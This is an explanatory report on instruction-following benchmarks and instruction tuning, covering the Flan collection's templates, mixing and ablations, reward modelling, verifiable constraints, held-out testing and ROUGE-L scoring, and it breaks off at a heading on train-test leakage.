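# Instruction-following benchmarks for language models: how they are built, what they measure and where they fall short

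## What it means for a model to follow an instruction

An instruction-following benchmark is a fixed set of written prompts and a scoring method that researchers use to test whether a language model does what a user tells it to do. A prompt may ask for a label for a film review, a summary within a word limit or a two-paragraph letter to a landlord. Such tests became common after 2021, when models followed written instructions inconsistently and developers began to train them specifically to do so.

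### From continuing text to answering requests

A language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). In pretraining, developers adjust the model's internal numbers until it predicts the next token well across a very large body of text, much of it from the web. The pretrained model, also called a base model, writes by picking a likely token, adding it to the text and repeating.

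Training a model to predict text does not reward it for following instructions. On a web page, an answer may follow an instruction, but so may more instructions. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives examples from GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020. Asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced three more story assignments. Shown some code and asked what a certain list in it was for, it produced four multiple-choice options and stopped. Ouyang and colleagues chose these prompts to illustrate the problem, and GPT-3 did answer the code question about half the time. Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, gave another example in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). He said that GPT-3, asked to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old, might set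 out the theories of gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, because it was predicting how such a text would continue on a random web page.

One remedy that needs no training is to add a few solved examples to the prompt. This is called a few-shot prompt, while a zero-shot prompt gives only the instruction. The examples form a pattern, and the answer becomes its natural continuation. For example, after "dog: chien, sea: mer, house:" the most likely next word is "maison".

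Instruction tuning is the more lasting remedy. Developers train the model further on written instructions paired with good responses, until a response is what the model is most likely to produce after an instruction. Google Research's *Introducing FLAN* presented an early instruction-tuned model and a forerunner of the Flan collection of training data. It gives "Classify this movie review as positive or negative" as a typical instruction. According to *Are Humans Evolved Instruction Followers?* (2026), instruction-tuned models usually show strong zero-shot performance on tasks absent from the training, sometimes matching larger models without this tuning.

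Later evidence suggests that instruction tuning teaches models less than one might think. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (Hewitt, 2024) trained models on responses alone, with the instructions removed, and they still followed instructions. Models trained on a single narrow kind of instruction-response pair, such as requests for poems, also wrote ordinary recipes when asked for them. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) compares how well base and instruction-tuned versions of OLMo 2, an open family of models, keep track of things in a story. Tuning raised accuracy by up to 52.4 percentage points when the models were asked explicit questions. It brought no improvement on an implicit measure of the same ability, and the one-billion-parameter model fell from 88.5% to 78.0%. A base model's low score on a question-and-answer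 test may therefore reflect difficulty with answering questions more than a lack of knowledge.

Developers usually add a round of training on human preferences. For InstructGPT, the tuned version of GPT-3, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and worked in three steps. The contractors wrote model answers, on which GPT-3 trained by imitation. They then ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt, and these rankings trained a second model, the reward model, to give each response a number. The difference between two numbers stands for the odds that a person would prefer one response to the other:

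P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A))

Two responses with equal rewards are each expected to win half the time, and a response whose reward is 2 higher is expected to win about 88% of the time. In the last step, the language model wrote responses, the reward model scored them, and training made high-scoring responses more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the model that the imitation step had produced. Raters preferred InstructGPT's outputs to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had a few-shot prompt. They even preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) described the process as unlocking abilities that GPT-3 already had, since it used less than 2% of the computation and data of pretraining.

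Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program that checks the output. The program compares the answer to a mathematics problem with the known one, or runs the model's code against tests. RLVR has done very well in mathematics and coding but has trouble elsewhere, because success on open-ended tasks is "often ambiguous, multidimensional" and no single fixed criterion captures it (*Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward*, 2026). *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (2025) turns open-ended material into multiple-choice questions about candidate responses, so that a program can check the model's choice.

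This training makes it hard to test whether a model follows instructions, because a model that labels reviews correctly may have learned only to label reviews. Researchers therefore distinguish held-in tasks, which are of kinds included in the training, from held-out tasks, which are not. *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?* (2023) also distinguishes work that aims at unseen tasks from work that aims at unseen instructions. FLAN is an example of work on unseen tasks, since it was trained on some families of tasks and tested on others. Researchers working on unseen instructions train models on a wide variety of instructions, with no clear boundaries between tasks, and test them on the kinds of requests users make.

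### Requests and constraints

Most prompts in these tests combine a request, which is the task the user wants done, with one or more constraints, which are conditions the response must meet. In "Describe this kettle in exactly three paragraphs without the word 'boil'", the request is to describe the kettle, and the constraints are the paragraph count and the forbidden word.

Benchmark builders explicitly separate the task from its constraints. The prompt template of *SEQUOR* (2026), a test of constraint following over several turns of conversation, has one slot for the task and another for the constraint. *ComplexIF* (2026), another multi-turn test, uses the term "carrier task" for what remains when all the constraints are removed. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) used a language model to remove the constraints from prompts in two older tests, IFEval and InFoBench,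 leaving 823 requests to which the researchers could add new constraints.

Tasks and constraints cannot always be separated cleanly. *ComplexIF* discarded 71 tasks because their constraints belonged to four types that would not combine with free-form topics or with other constraints. A program also cannot check every constraint. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT's performance dropped on instructions with several explicit constraints, such as a request for ten films made in the 1930s and set in France. A program can count the films, but checking that each is set in France requires knowledge of the film.

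The constraints that a program can check are mostly simple. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) counts 8,887 checkable constraints in about 5,000 prompts from VerInstruct, a dataset built around such constraints, or 1.78 per prompt. Almost a third require the response to contain a given word or phrase. Another 22% fix the number of paragraphs, 18% fix how the response begins, and 7% set a word count. A short program that checks whether a response meets such a constraint is called a verifier.

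### Closed, semi-open-ended and open-ended tasks

The tasks that a user might set differ in how many answers are acceptable and in how fully the prompt states the standard for judging those answers.

Suppose that a critic has reviewed a café. The soup was cold and the waiter forgot the table twice, though the bread was the best in town. "Label this review as positive or negative" is a closed task: it has one correct answer or a short list of allowed ones, and a program can compare the response with a stored key. (The key here presumably reads "negative", but the bread makes it arguable, and closed tasks have their own disputes of this kind.)

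The instruction "Summarise this review in under 50 words without commas" is semi-open-ended. Many different summaries would satisfy it, but each must meet two constraints that a program can check by counting words and searching for commas. The prompt relies on the common understanding that a summary should also be true to the review and keep its important points. Neither check tests for this, so the one-word response "Bread" would pass both.

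A regular customer of the café, furious at the review, then writes to the critic, who asks the model, "Help me reply to this." This task is open-ended. Part of the standard for a good reply is unstated and depends on what the critic wants to achieve. The critic may want to end the quarrel, stand by the verdict or admit that the soup may have been worse than usual that day, and a reply that suits one aim can ruin another. A good response might begin by asking what the critic wants the reply to do.

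Tasks can move between these classes as someone writes down more of the standard. *When Does an Interpretation Count as Established?* (2026) describes this shift in DeepResearch Bench II, a test of research reports. Its builders extracted the facts and inferences that a good report must contain from survey articles by experts. Reports can still differ, but the criteria temporarily turn openness into "a set of checkable task conditions", which makes comparison possible and failures easy to locate. The criteria do not test whether a system could have framed the question better than the experts did.

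Counting acceptable answers is not enough by itself. For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), a study of how similar language models' outputs are, researchers asked people whether a query could reasonably allow several different and similarly valid answers. A majority said yes for 89 of 100 sampled queries. The comma-free summary and the reply to the angry customer would both pass that test, although a program can check much of the summary and almost nothing in the reply. *Generation Space Size* (2025) sorts prompts by whether diverse responses are desirable. Its "constrain" class, for prompts where they are not, includes tasks that require "specific instructions", so the summary might well belong there.

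"Semi-open-ended" has no standard definition. Wen, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Perception of Knowledge Boundary for Large Language Models through Semi-open-ended Question Answering*, use it for questions with many potential answers, some well founded and others ambiguous; "Which animals recognise themselves in a mirror?" would be an example. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CoSpace*, a test of spatial perception, use it for questions that look open but have a hidden list of answers, such as the points of the compass. Li, Yuan and Xu (2026), in *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement*, label an answer "semi_open" when it can be written in several equivalent ways, as with the number that solves a word problem or a function that adds two integers. Other papers have no middle category. *Verifier-Harness Co-Evolution for Training-Free Self-Improvement on Open-Ended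 Tasks* (2026) classifies IFBench as "verifiable" and MultiChallenge as "open-ended", though the prompts of both contain constraints.

This report uses "instruction following" for tasks like the café summary, which allow many acceptable responses, each subject to constraints that a person or a program can check. The compass directions and the word problem are closed tasks by this definition. The adding function comes closer to meeting it, since many different programs would pass the same tests.

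### Compliance, quality and purpose

A user who asks for a summary without commas and within a word limit might want to paste it into a spreadsheet file that uses commas to separate columns. A 40-word response with no commas but a line break in the middle follows the instruction exactly and may still break the file. A 52-word response that exceeds the limit violates the instruction but would probably do no harm. Either response might also be a poor summary.

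A benchmark can try to measure whether a response follows the wording of the prompt, how good the answer is, or whether it serves the user's purpose, and a response can do well on any of these while failing the others. Ouyang and colleagues had raters record separately whether a response attempted the right task, whether it satisfied the stated constraint, and how good it was overall on a scale from 1 to 7. Purpose was harder to measure because the raters had not written the prompts and could only infer what the users had meant. The raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

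*Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) similarly distinguishes between an agent that does what I instruct and one that does what I intend, and reports a fairly clear consensus among technical researchers against very literal obedience. It adds that intentions can also be faulty. A critic who wants help writing a crushing insult to the angry customer has a clear purpose, but helping may not be the best thing to do.

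Conflating compliance with quality has measurable effects. Zhou and Shbita (2026), in *Evaluating Ill-Defined Tasks in Large Language Models*, scored a mock model that outputs "AAA" for every prompt. On IFEval, where programs check all the constraints, it scored 17.55, not far below the 19.72 of GPT-2, a real but very old model. "AAA" would also pass both checks on the café summary because it is short and has no commas. A score this low is almost no evidence of whether a model's output depends on the request. Zhou and Shbita ask benchmark makers to document which aspects of behaviour they measure, such as constraint compliance or semantic adequacy, and to explicitly exclude the others.

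### Why test makers favour semi-open-ended tasks

People mostly ask language models for free text. In the sample of customer prompts that Ouyang and colleagues sorted by use, 45.6% called for generating text and another 11.2% for brainstorming, while classification and question answering together made up about 18%. The sample covers only one company's customers in the early 2020s, but it helps explain why a test made only of closed tasks looked unrepresentative. Raters also preferred InstructGPT to a version of GPT-3 tuned on FLAN's data 78% of the time, which Ouyang and colleagues attribute partly to academic datasets being weighted toward tasks that are easy to score.

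Verifiers can score part of that free text with very little computation, and they return the same verdict every time. Zhou and Shbita compare six benchmarks and count only IFEval as objective and reproducible. The other five rely wholly or partly on LLM judges, which are language models that grade other models' responses. On one of the five, ComplexBench, scores varied by up to 2% when the same judge graded the same outputs repeatedly.

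New test items are also easy to produce. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* pools 83 types of constraint from IFEval and IFBench, which allow some 92,000 different sets of three, not counting the choice of request to attach them to. The same verifiers can supply the reward in RLVR, so a developer who has built a test already has most of a training signal. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* uses verifiers only for explicit requirements such as length and required phrases. For meaning and quality, it relies on rubrics (lists of separate questions about a response) and an overall score.

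## How the Flan collection turns existing datasets into instructions

Flan is a collection of training examples for instruction tuning, which researchers at Google made mostly by rewriting datasets that other people had labelled. Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) described the first version, Flan 2021, in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* and used it to train the FLAN model. Flan 2022 merges Flan 2021 with collections from other groups and adds some new tasks. In *The Flan Collection*, Longpre, Hou and colleagues (2023) tested which steps in making Flan 2022 matter by leaving out one step at a time and training the same model again.

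The Flan collection reuses existing datasets because, according to Google Research, writing a large and varied set of instructions from scratch would have taken considerable resources. Researchers had already spent years labelling film reviews as positive or negative, pairing questions with answers and matching articles to summaries. Each of these datasets contains inputs and correct outputs, and lacks only an instruction to connect them.

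### Choosing datasets and writing templates

Wei and colleagues chose 62 public datasets and sorted them into twelve clusters by task type, such as translation, summarisation and sentiment analysis. They used the clusters mainly to keep training tasks separate from test tasks.

One cluster covers textual entailment, also known as natural language inference. The task is to decide whether one text, the premise, supports another, the hypothesis. A record from the Commitment Bank, a small entailment dataset, shows what happens to the data at each step. Its premise is a snippet of conversation about riding an exercise bike that ends "I can't say that I really enjoy it." The hypothesis is "she really enjoys it". The label is "no", meaning the premise does not support the hypothesis. Other records have the label "yes" or "it's impossible to say".

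Wei and colleagues wrote ten templates by hand for each dataset to turn such records into instructions. A template is a fixed wording with blanks for the fields of a record. One entailment template contains the premise, followed by a question about whether the hypothesis follows from the paragraph above. Another contains the direct question of whether the premise entails the hypothesis. A program picks one of the ten templates at random for each record and fills in the blanks. Each dataset needs its own templates because datasets in the same cluster differ in detail. For example, one sentiment dataset contains film reviews and another Yelp reviews.

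Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021) used the same method for P3, the Public Pool of Prompts, in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*. A P3 template has one part for the input and one for the answer. An entailment input might read "If {Premise} is true, is it also true that {Hypothesis}?", and the answer part converts the stored label (0, 1 or 2) into "yes", "maybe" or "no". Under this template, the bike record's answer is still "no", but Flan's "it's impossible to say" becomes "maybe". Thirty-six volunteers from 24 institutions wrote the P3 templates. They could be creative, as long as a fluent English speaker who had never seen the task could understand the result.

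For classification tasks, Wei and colleagues also added the word OPTIONS and a list of the allowed answers to the end of the prompt. Earlier researchers had compared the probabilities a model gave to "yes" and "no" and taken the more likely word as its answer. That method can go wrong when a model divides its probability among many ways of agreeing, such as "yes", "certainly" and "it does", because "yes" alone may then be less likely than "no" even though the agreeing answers together are more likely. The list addresses this problem by specifying which wordings count.

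Wei and colleagues wrote ten templates per dataset so that the model would not fix on any particular wording, but the number mattered less than they had expected. When they trained versions of FLAN with one, four or ten templates per dataset, they found almost no difference on unseen tasks. Using four datasets per cluster instead of one raised average performance by almost 10%. Sanh and colleagues, however, found that more templates raised their model's median score on unseen tasks and made its scores vary less with the wording of the prompt. Size may explain part of the disagreement, since FLAN has 137 billion parameters and their model, T0, has 11 billion. The FLAN result fits with Hewitt's later experiments on training with responses alone.

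### Turning tasks around

A labelled record can also produce a second task if the model has to write part of the original input, which researchers call input inversion. An inverted template for the bike record might show the conversation and require a sentence that the conversation contradicts, with "she really enjoys it" as the answer. In Wei and colleagues' data, up to three of the ten templates for a dataset invert the task this way. For a sentiment dataset, the model has to write a film review.

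Inversion turns a closed task into an open-ended one. The original entailment question allows three answers, but the inverted version has many good ones, since the conversation also contradicts "cycling is her favourite part of the day". The dataset contains only one of them, and training makes the model more likely to produce that one. P3's contributors could also write inverted templates, such as one that asks for a document to match a summary. Sanh and colleagues trained on these templates but left them out of their tests, because the original datasets' scoring methods no longer applied.

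Three of the merged collections, Flan 2021, P3 and Super-Natural Instructions, already contained some inverted tasks, so Longpre and colleagues added inversions only for the remaining data. The model had to reconstruct the conversation that led to a given dialogue turn, or write the problem that a given computer program solves. They added three inverted examples for every ten ordinary ones, a ratio they chose for simplicity and because it roughly matched earlier work.

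### Mixing zero-shot, few-shot and chain-of-thought prompts

The steps so far produce zero-shot prompts. To make a few-shot prompt, a program takes several records from the same dataset, formats each with a template, adds the answers and places the new record at the end. The bike record would then follow two, three or five solved entailment questions, the numbers that Longpre and colleagues used. Their program also varies whether the instruction comes before or after the solved examples, changes the separators and sometimes omits the list of answer options.

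A chain-of-thought prompt asks the model to explain its reasoning step by step and give the answer. Training on such a prompt requires a written explanation for the model to imitate, but the bike record has only a label. Someone would have to write, for instance, that people say "I can't say that I enjoy it" to say politely that they don't. Adding an explanation gives the record three parts (question, explanation and answer), which allows more inversions. Flan 2022 includes every arrangement in which the model must produce at least one of the three.

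This table shows the bike record in each form. The wording of the last two rows is invented for illustration.

| Form | What the model reads | What it should write |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | The conversation, then: Based on the paragraph above can we conclude that "she really enjoys it"? Allowed answers: no, yes, impossible to say | No |
| Few-shot | Two, three or five entailment questions with their answers, then the zero-shot prompt | No |
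| Inverted | The conversation, then: Write a sentence that this conversation contradicts. | She really enjoys it. |
| Chain of thought | The zero-shot prompt, then: Explain your reasoning before you answer. | "I can't say that I really enjoy it" is a polite way of saying that she does not enjoy it. The answer is no. |

Before Flan 2022, most developers trained a model for either zero-shot or few-shot prompts, but not both. Ouyang and colleagues had mixed the two for InstructGPT but did not examine the effect. Longpre and colleagues found that mixing them improved performance on both, although they had expected training on one kind to reduce performance on the other. Making as little as 5% of the training prompts few-shot markedly improved zero-shot scores, and making 10% or more of them zero-shot improved few-shot scores. The best results came anywhere between 10% and 90% few-shot prompts,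 so the exact proportion hardly mattered.

### Balancing the sources

Datasets vary widely in size. The Commitment Bank has 250 training records, of which Wei and colleagues used 200 for training and kept 50 for choosing between templates. The third round of Adversarial NLI, another entailment dataset, has 100,459. Random sampling from the combined training records would pick about 500 from Adversarial NLI for every one from the Commitment Bank.

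Wei and colleagues limited this imbalance in two ways. They kept at most 30,000 training records from any dataset, which reduces the ratio to 150 to 1. They then drew from each dataset in proportion to its size, but counted no dataset as larger than 3,000:

p_i = min(n_i, 3000) / Σ_j min(n_j, 3000)

Here n_i is the number of training records in dataset i, p_i is the chance that the next training example comes from it, and the sum runs over all datasets in the mixture. The ratio between the two entailment datasets falls to 15 to 1. If the other 61 datasets all reached the ceiling of 3,000, about one training example in 900 would come from the Commitment Bank. Sanh and colleagues used a much looser rule for T0, which reduced the weight only of datasets with more than 500,000 examples.

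Longpre and colleagues also had to decide how much weight to give each collection in Flan 2022. They gave 46% to Flan 2021 together with new dialogue and programming tasks, 28% to P3 and 25% to Super-Natural Instructions. To narrow down the weights, they trained models on an equal mixture with one source left out at a time and measured how far the scores fell. They made the remaining choices by what they call "practitioner's intuition".

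### The merged collections and what they count as a task

According to Longpre and Roberts's (2023) blog post *The Flan Collection*, Flan 2022 combines Flan 2021, P3 and Natural Instructions with new dialogue, programming and reasoning tasks. Natural Instructions is the oldest of these collections. It takes the written guidelines that crowdworkers followed to build nine datasets and divides them into 61 narrow tasks, such as writing a question about a passage or writing a wrong answer to a question.

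*Super-NaturalInstructions* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) expanded that collection to 1,616 tasks of 76 types in 55 languages. Eighty-eight contributors submitted tasks, and one or two other experts reviewed each task, usually over four to six rounds. Each task has a full definition and a few correct and incorrect examples with explanations. The definitions average 56.6 words, compared with 8.2 for Flan 2021 instructions. The bike record would come with a paragraph on what entailment means and two pairs of texts, one judged correctly and one incorrectly, with the reason for each. No task has more than 6,500 records, which limits imbalance from the start.

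The next table gives the size of each collection as Longpre and colleagues report it.

| Collection | Released | Tasks | Examples | What one task is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Instructions | April 2021 | 61 | 620,000 | One step in building a dataset |
| Flan 2021 | September 2021 | 62 | 4.4 million | One dataset |
| P3 | October 2021 | 62 | 12 million | One dataset |
| Super-Natural Instructions | April 2022 | 1,613 | 5 million | One written definition with its records |
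| Flan 2022 | October 2022 | 1,836 | 15 million | A mixture of the above |

The task counts are not comparable, because each group defines "task" differently. Sanh and colleagues define a task as a general ability that a group of datasets tests, so all entailment datasets count as one task, and their 62 datasets make up only twelve. P3 had grown to 177 datasets with 2,073 templates by the time their paper appeared. In Super-Natural Instructions, a single dataset can produce several tasks if contributors write several definitions for it. Wang and colleagues give a total of 1,616 tasks, three more than the table.

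The totals for Flan 2022 do not agree either. Longpre and colleagues give 1,836 tasks in most places, but 1,873 when they describe their experiment on the number of tasks. They ran their experiments on a slightly earlier version of the collection than the one they released, which may account for the difference. They also estimate that Flan 2022 contains 2,067 of the 2,207 tasks in OPT-IML, a similar collection from 2022. That is more tasks than Flan 2022 has in total, because the estimate follows OPT-IML's way of counting, which counts the same task again when it appears in several source collections. The lists of datasets and their weights are therefore a better basis for comparing two training collections than the number of tasks, which is only a rough guide.

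### What each step contributes

Longpre and colleagues measured how much each step helped by ablation, which means repeating an experiment with one part of the method removed. They trained one copy of T5, an open language model from Google, on the full Flan 2022 mixture, using the version with 3 billion parameters. For four other copies, they left out chain-of-thought data, the added inversions, balancing or few-shot templates in turn. They then tested every copy with zero-shot and few-shot prompts.

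"The Flan Collection" uses four sets of tests. The held-in score is the average over eight question-answering and entailment datasets that were also in the training collection, but the test uses separate examples from them. The chain-of-thought score is the average over five datasets of arithmetic and commonsense questions, for which the model had to explain its reasoning.

Longpre and colleagues held the other two sets out of training. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) consists of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects, including the sciences, the humanities, business and health. Every question has four options, so a model that guesses scores about 25%. Super-Natural Instructions included some MMLU tasks, so Longpre and colleagues removed those tasks from the training data. BIG-Bench Hard is a set of 23 tasks on which PaLM, a large Google model from 2022, scored below the average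 human rater. The tasks come from BIG-Bench, a larger collection by many contributors.

In each cell of this table, the first number is the zero-shot score and the second the few-shot score.

| Training data | Held-in | Chain of thought | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Flan 2022 | 73.8 / 74.8 | 35.8 / 34.1 | 50.3 / 52.4 | 26.2 / 39.3 |
| Without chain of thought | 73.3 / 73.2 | 28.8 / 24.6 | 47.5 / 46.9 | 18.2 / 30.0 |
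| Without input inversion | 73.8 / 74.1 | 32.2 / 23.5 | 41.7 / 41.2 | 18.4 / 24.2 |
| Without balancing | 71.2 / 73.1 | 32.3 / 30.5 | 45.4 / 45.8 | 15.1 / 24.3 |
| Without few-shot templates | 72.5 / 62.2 | 38.9 / 28.6 | 47.3 / 38.7 | 27.6 / 30.8 |

Input inversion made the largest difference to zero-shot MMLU, which fell from 50.3 to 41.7 without it. It made almost no difference to the held-in tasks, so a developer looking only at those scores would have missed its benefit. MMLU does not ask models to write questions from answers, so the benefit probably comes from the added variety. The 8.6-point drop is still surprisingly large, given that the main source collections already contained inverted tasks.

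Without balancing, the zero-shot MMLU score fell to 45.4, and every other score fell too. Removing the few-shot templates lowered scores most on few-shot prompts, where held-in accuracy dropped from 74.8 to 62.2. The model trained without those templates did worse with solved examples in its prompt than without them, by about 10 points on the held-in tasks and almost 9 on MMLU, apparently because its instruction tuning had included no such prompts.

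Longpre and Roberts write that mixing the kinds of prompt improves results for all of them, but their table does not fully support this. The model trained without few-shot templates had the best zero-shot scores of the five models on chain of thought (38.9, against 35.8 for the full mixture) and on BIG-Bench Hard (27.6 against 26.2). The researchers report one figure per setting, with no spread across repeated runs, so differences this small are weak evidence either way, unlike the drops of 8 points or more.

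Longpre and colleagues also trained the same T5 model on each of the older collections separately. On zero-shot MMLU, the model scored 46.1 with P3, 41.4 with Flan 2021 and 35.6 with Super-Natural Instructions, compared with 50.3 with Flan 2022. The gap was much wider with few-shot prompts, where Flan 2022 reached 52.4 and none of the older collections exceeded 34.8. Flan 2021 still had the best zero-shot score on BIG-Bench Hard, at 28.1. The collections differ in their templates and kinds of prompt as well as their datasets, so the comparison cannot show which datasets are best.

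The experiment that left out one source at a time gives better evidence on that question. With all sources weighted equally, the model scored 47.3 on MMLU. The score fell to 44.7 without the part of P3 that Flan 2021 lacks and to 45.7 without Flan 2021. Removing Super-Natural Instructions lowered it by only half a point, although that collection supplied 1,556 of the 1,836 tasks. Removing the chain-of-thought data had little effect on MMLU but lowered the chain-of-thought score from 41.4 to 29.1.

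The final weights raised MMLU from 47.3 to 48.1 and lowered the chain-of-thought score from 41.4 to 40.1. The MMLU gain is much smaller than the 4.9 points that balancing seemed to add in the ablation. The two experiments differ in more than their weights, since the balanced model scores 48.1 in one and at least 50.3 in the other. Balancing helped, but a developer with a different mixture should not count on a 5-point gain.

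### How scores change with the number of tasks

Longpre and colleagues tested the effect of adding tasks by training T5 models of five sizes on random selections of 8, 25, 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800 tasks, and on the whole collection. Every selection included the held-in tasks, so the researchers could see how well a model maintained its performance on those tasks while it learned others.

Held-in scores peaked at around 200 tasks and then declined. A likely reason is that the held-in tasks share the model's capacity and training time with a growing number of other tasks. The larger models peaked later and declined less, as one would expect if capacity is the problem.

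Scores on the held-out tasks kept rising up to the full collection for every model size except the smallest. The rise was roughly log-linear, so each doubling of the number of tasks added about the same number of points. Going from 900 tasks to 1,800 helps about as much as going from 100 to 200, even though it adds nine times as many tasks. A developer who wants the best results on a few known tasks could stop at a few hundred training tasks, but one who cannot predict what users will ask has reason to add more.

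Two years earlier, Wei and colleagues had found that instruction tuning made models of 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at unseen tasks. They suggested that learning about 40 training tasks had used up the models' whole capacity. The T5 results make that explanation doubtful, since models well under 8 billion parameters kept improving with more than 1,800 tasks. They do not refute the earlier finding, because the T5 experiment compared more tuning tasks with fewer and had no untuned baseline, and because the two studies used different kinds of pretrained model.

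A task count also leaves out what the tasks contain. Super-Natural Instructions supplies about 85% of Flan 2022's tasks but had one of the smallest effects on MMLU. A random selection of 200 tasks would include around 170 from that collection. Longpre and colleagues warn against expecting further gains beyond 1,800 tasks without attention to variety and quality. In Wei and colleagues' experiments, average performance on unseen tasks rose with each added cluster of training tasks except sentiment analysis.

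### Short answers in training and testing

Flan is a training collection, and the scores above come from separate tests that mostly have short, fixed answers. An MMLU answer is one of four options, an entailment answer is one of two or three labels, and an arithmetic answer is a single number. Flan 2022 prepared models well for these closed tasks. When Longpre and colleagues trained models further on a single task, Flan-T5, the version of T5 tuned on Flan 2022, learned faster than plain T5 and usually ended up more accurate. On tasks with little training data, Flan-T5 sometimes did better without further training than T5 did with it.

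The tests are much less informative about requests with constraints, such as a summary in under 50 words without commas. Flan 2021 includes eleven summarisation datasets, as well as translation and descriptions of structured data, so the model was trained on some longer answers. But Wei and colleagues and Sanh and colleagues both cut off answers at 256 tokens, roughly a paragraph or two. Flan 2021's instructions are usually a single sentence naming a familiar task, which leaves little room for constraints. Wei and colleagues list this as a limitation and leave tasks with longer or more specific instructions to future work.

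P3's editors removed templates that required explicit counting or numbered positions. If a dataset stored an answer as a position in a passage, the template had to ask for the words themselves. This was sensible for their purpose, but many constraints in later benchmarks require counting words and paragraphs. FLAN had trouble with such requests. For example, Wei and colleagues report that it could not return the second word of a sentence, and that when they asked it to answer a question in Danish, it translated the question into Danish.

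Longpre and colleagues expected human feedback and instructions written by language models to bring the next improvements on creative and conversational requests, and saw both as additions to a base like Flan.

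## Testing on unseen tasks, and checking that the instruction was read

A high score on held-out tasks suggests that instruction tuning has taught a model something more general than its training tasks, but the model can also score well by guessing among the allowed answers or recognising a familiar kind of input.

### Holding out a cluster of tasks

The simplest held-out test keeps one dataset out of training. Wei and colleagues wanted a stricter test, since a model trained on one entailment dataset has already been trained on the same task as other entailment datasets. They counted a task as unseen only if the training data contained nothing from its whole cluster. To test FLAN on entailment, they trained it on the other clusters. To test it on translation, they trained a separate copy without translation. Their "FLAN" results therefore come from several models, each trained with a different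 part of the training data left out.

Zero-shot FLAN beat zero-shot GPT-3 on 19 of 25 datasets and few-shot GPT-3 on 10, although FLAN is the smaller model. For these counts, the researchers used whichever template had worked best on a separate development set, and the choice could matter a lot. On the Commitment Bank, FLAN scored 83.9% with the best template but averaged 64.1% across templates, while few-shot GPT-3 scored 82.1%.

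GPT-3 is also a different model with different pretraining, so comparing FLAN with it does not isolate the effect of instruction tuning. FLAN's base model is a better comparison. This table gives zero-shot accuracy for all three models, with FLAN's averaged across templates.

| Dataset | Task | Base model | GPT-3 | FLAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | School science questions with four options | 41.8 | 57.6 | 77.4 |
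| Commitment Bank | Entailment | 42.9 | 46.4 | 64.1 |
| Adversarial NLI, third round | Entailment | 39.3 | 34.5 | 47.0 |
| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions about a passage | 81.0 | 60.5 | 80.2 |
| HellaSwag | Choosing the likeliest continuation of a text | 57.0 | 78.9 | 56.4 |

On BoolQ, FLAN beat GPT-3 by almost 20 points, but the base model had done slightly better still, so instruction tuning contributed nothing to the win. On OpenBookQA it added more than 35 points. HellaSwag did not benefit, and Wei and colleagues think this is because an instruction is nearly redundant when the task is to continue a text, which is what pretraining already teaches. (The base model received the prompts written for GPT-3, because it could not handle FLAN's instructions.)

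### Tk-Instruct and the ROUGE-L score

Wang and colleagues built a larger held-out test from Super-Natural Instructions. They set aside 12 of its 76 task types, which contain 119 tasks in English and 35 in other languages, and took up to 100 records from each task. They then trained the 11-billion-parameter version of T5 on 757 other English tasks to produce Tk-Instruct. Each prompt contained the task's full definition and two solved examples, so this was a few-shot test on tasks the model had not been trained on.

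Many of these tasks call for free text, which rarely matches a stored answer exactly. The researchers therefore scored responses with ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a reference answer. It finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, allowing gaps. If that sequence has L words, the response has c words and the reference has r words, the usual form of the score is:

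ROUGE-L = 2L / (c + r)

Suppose the reference is "the bread was the best in town", which has seven words. The response "the bread was best" has four words, all of which appear in the reference in order, so it scores 8/11, or 0.73. The response "the bread was not the best in town" contains the whole reference plus one word, so it scores 14/15, or 0.93, but it means the opposite. "No bakery nearby makes better loaves" scores 0, although it means much the same as the reference.

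The next table gives average scores on the unseen tasks, multiplied by 100. The score in the last column comes from the 13-billion-parameter multilingual version of Tk-Instruct.

| Method | English | Other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the answer of a solved example | 28.5 | 50.3 |
| T5 without instruction tuning | 30.2 | – |
| T0 | 32.3 | – |
| GPT-3 | 45.0 | 51.3 |
| InstructGPT | 52.1 | 52.8 |
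| Tk-Instruct | 62.0 | 66.1 |
| Model trained on the test tasks themselves | 74.3 | 94.0 |

Tk-Instruct beat InstructGPT by almost 10 points in English with about a sixteenth of the parameters. In the other languages, the program in the first row, which copies an answer from the prompt, scores 50.3, so GPT-3's score of 51.3 is almost no evidence that it could do the tasks.

Crowdworkers judged Tk-Instruct's responses at least as good as the reference answers for 77% of the records. Their judgments of the different methods had a correlation of 0.998 with the ROUGE-L scores. This supports using ROUGE-L averaged over many tasks, but the score can still mislead on a single task. In grammar correction, for example, most of the input is already correct, so a model that returns it unchanged gets a high score.

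### Leakage between training and test

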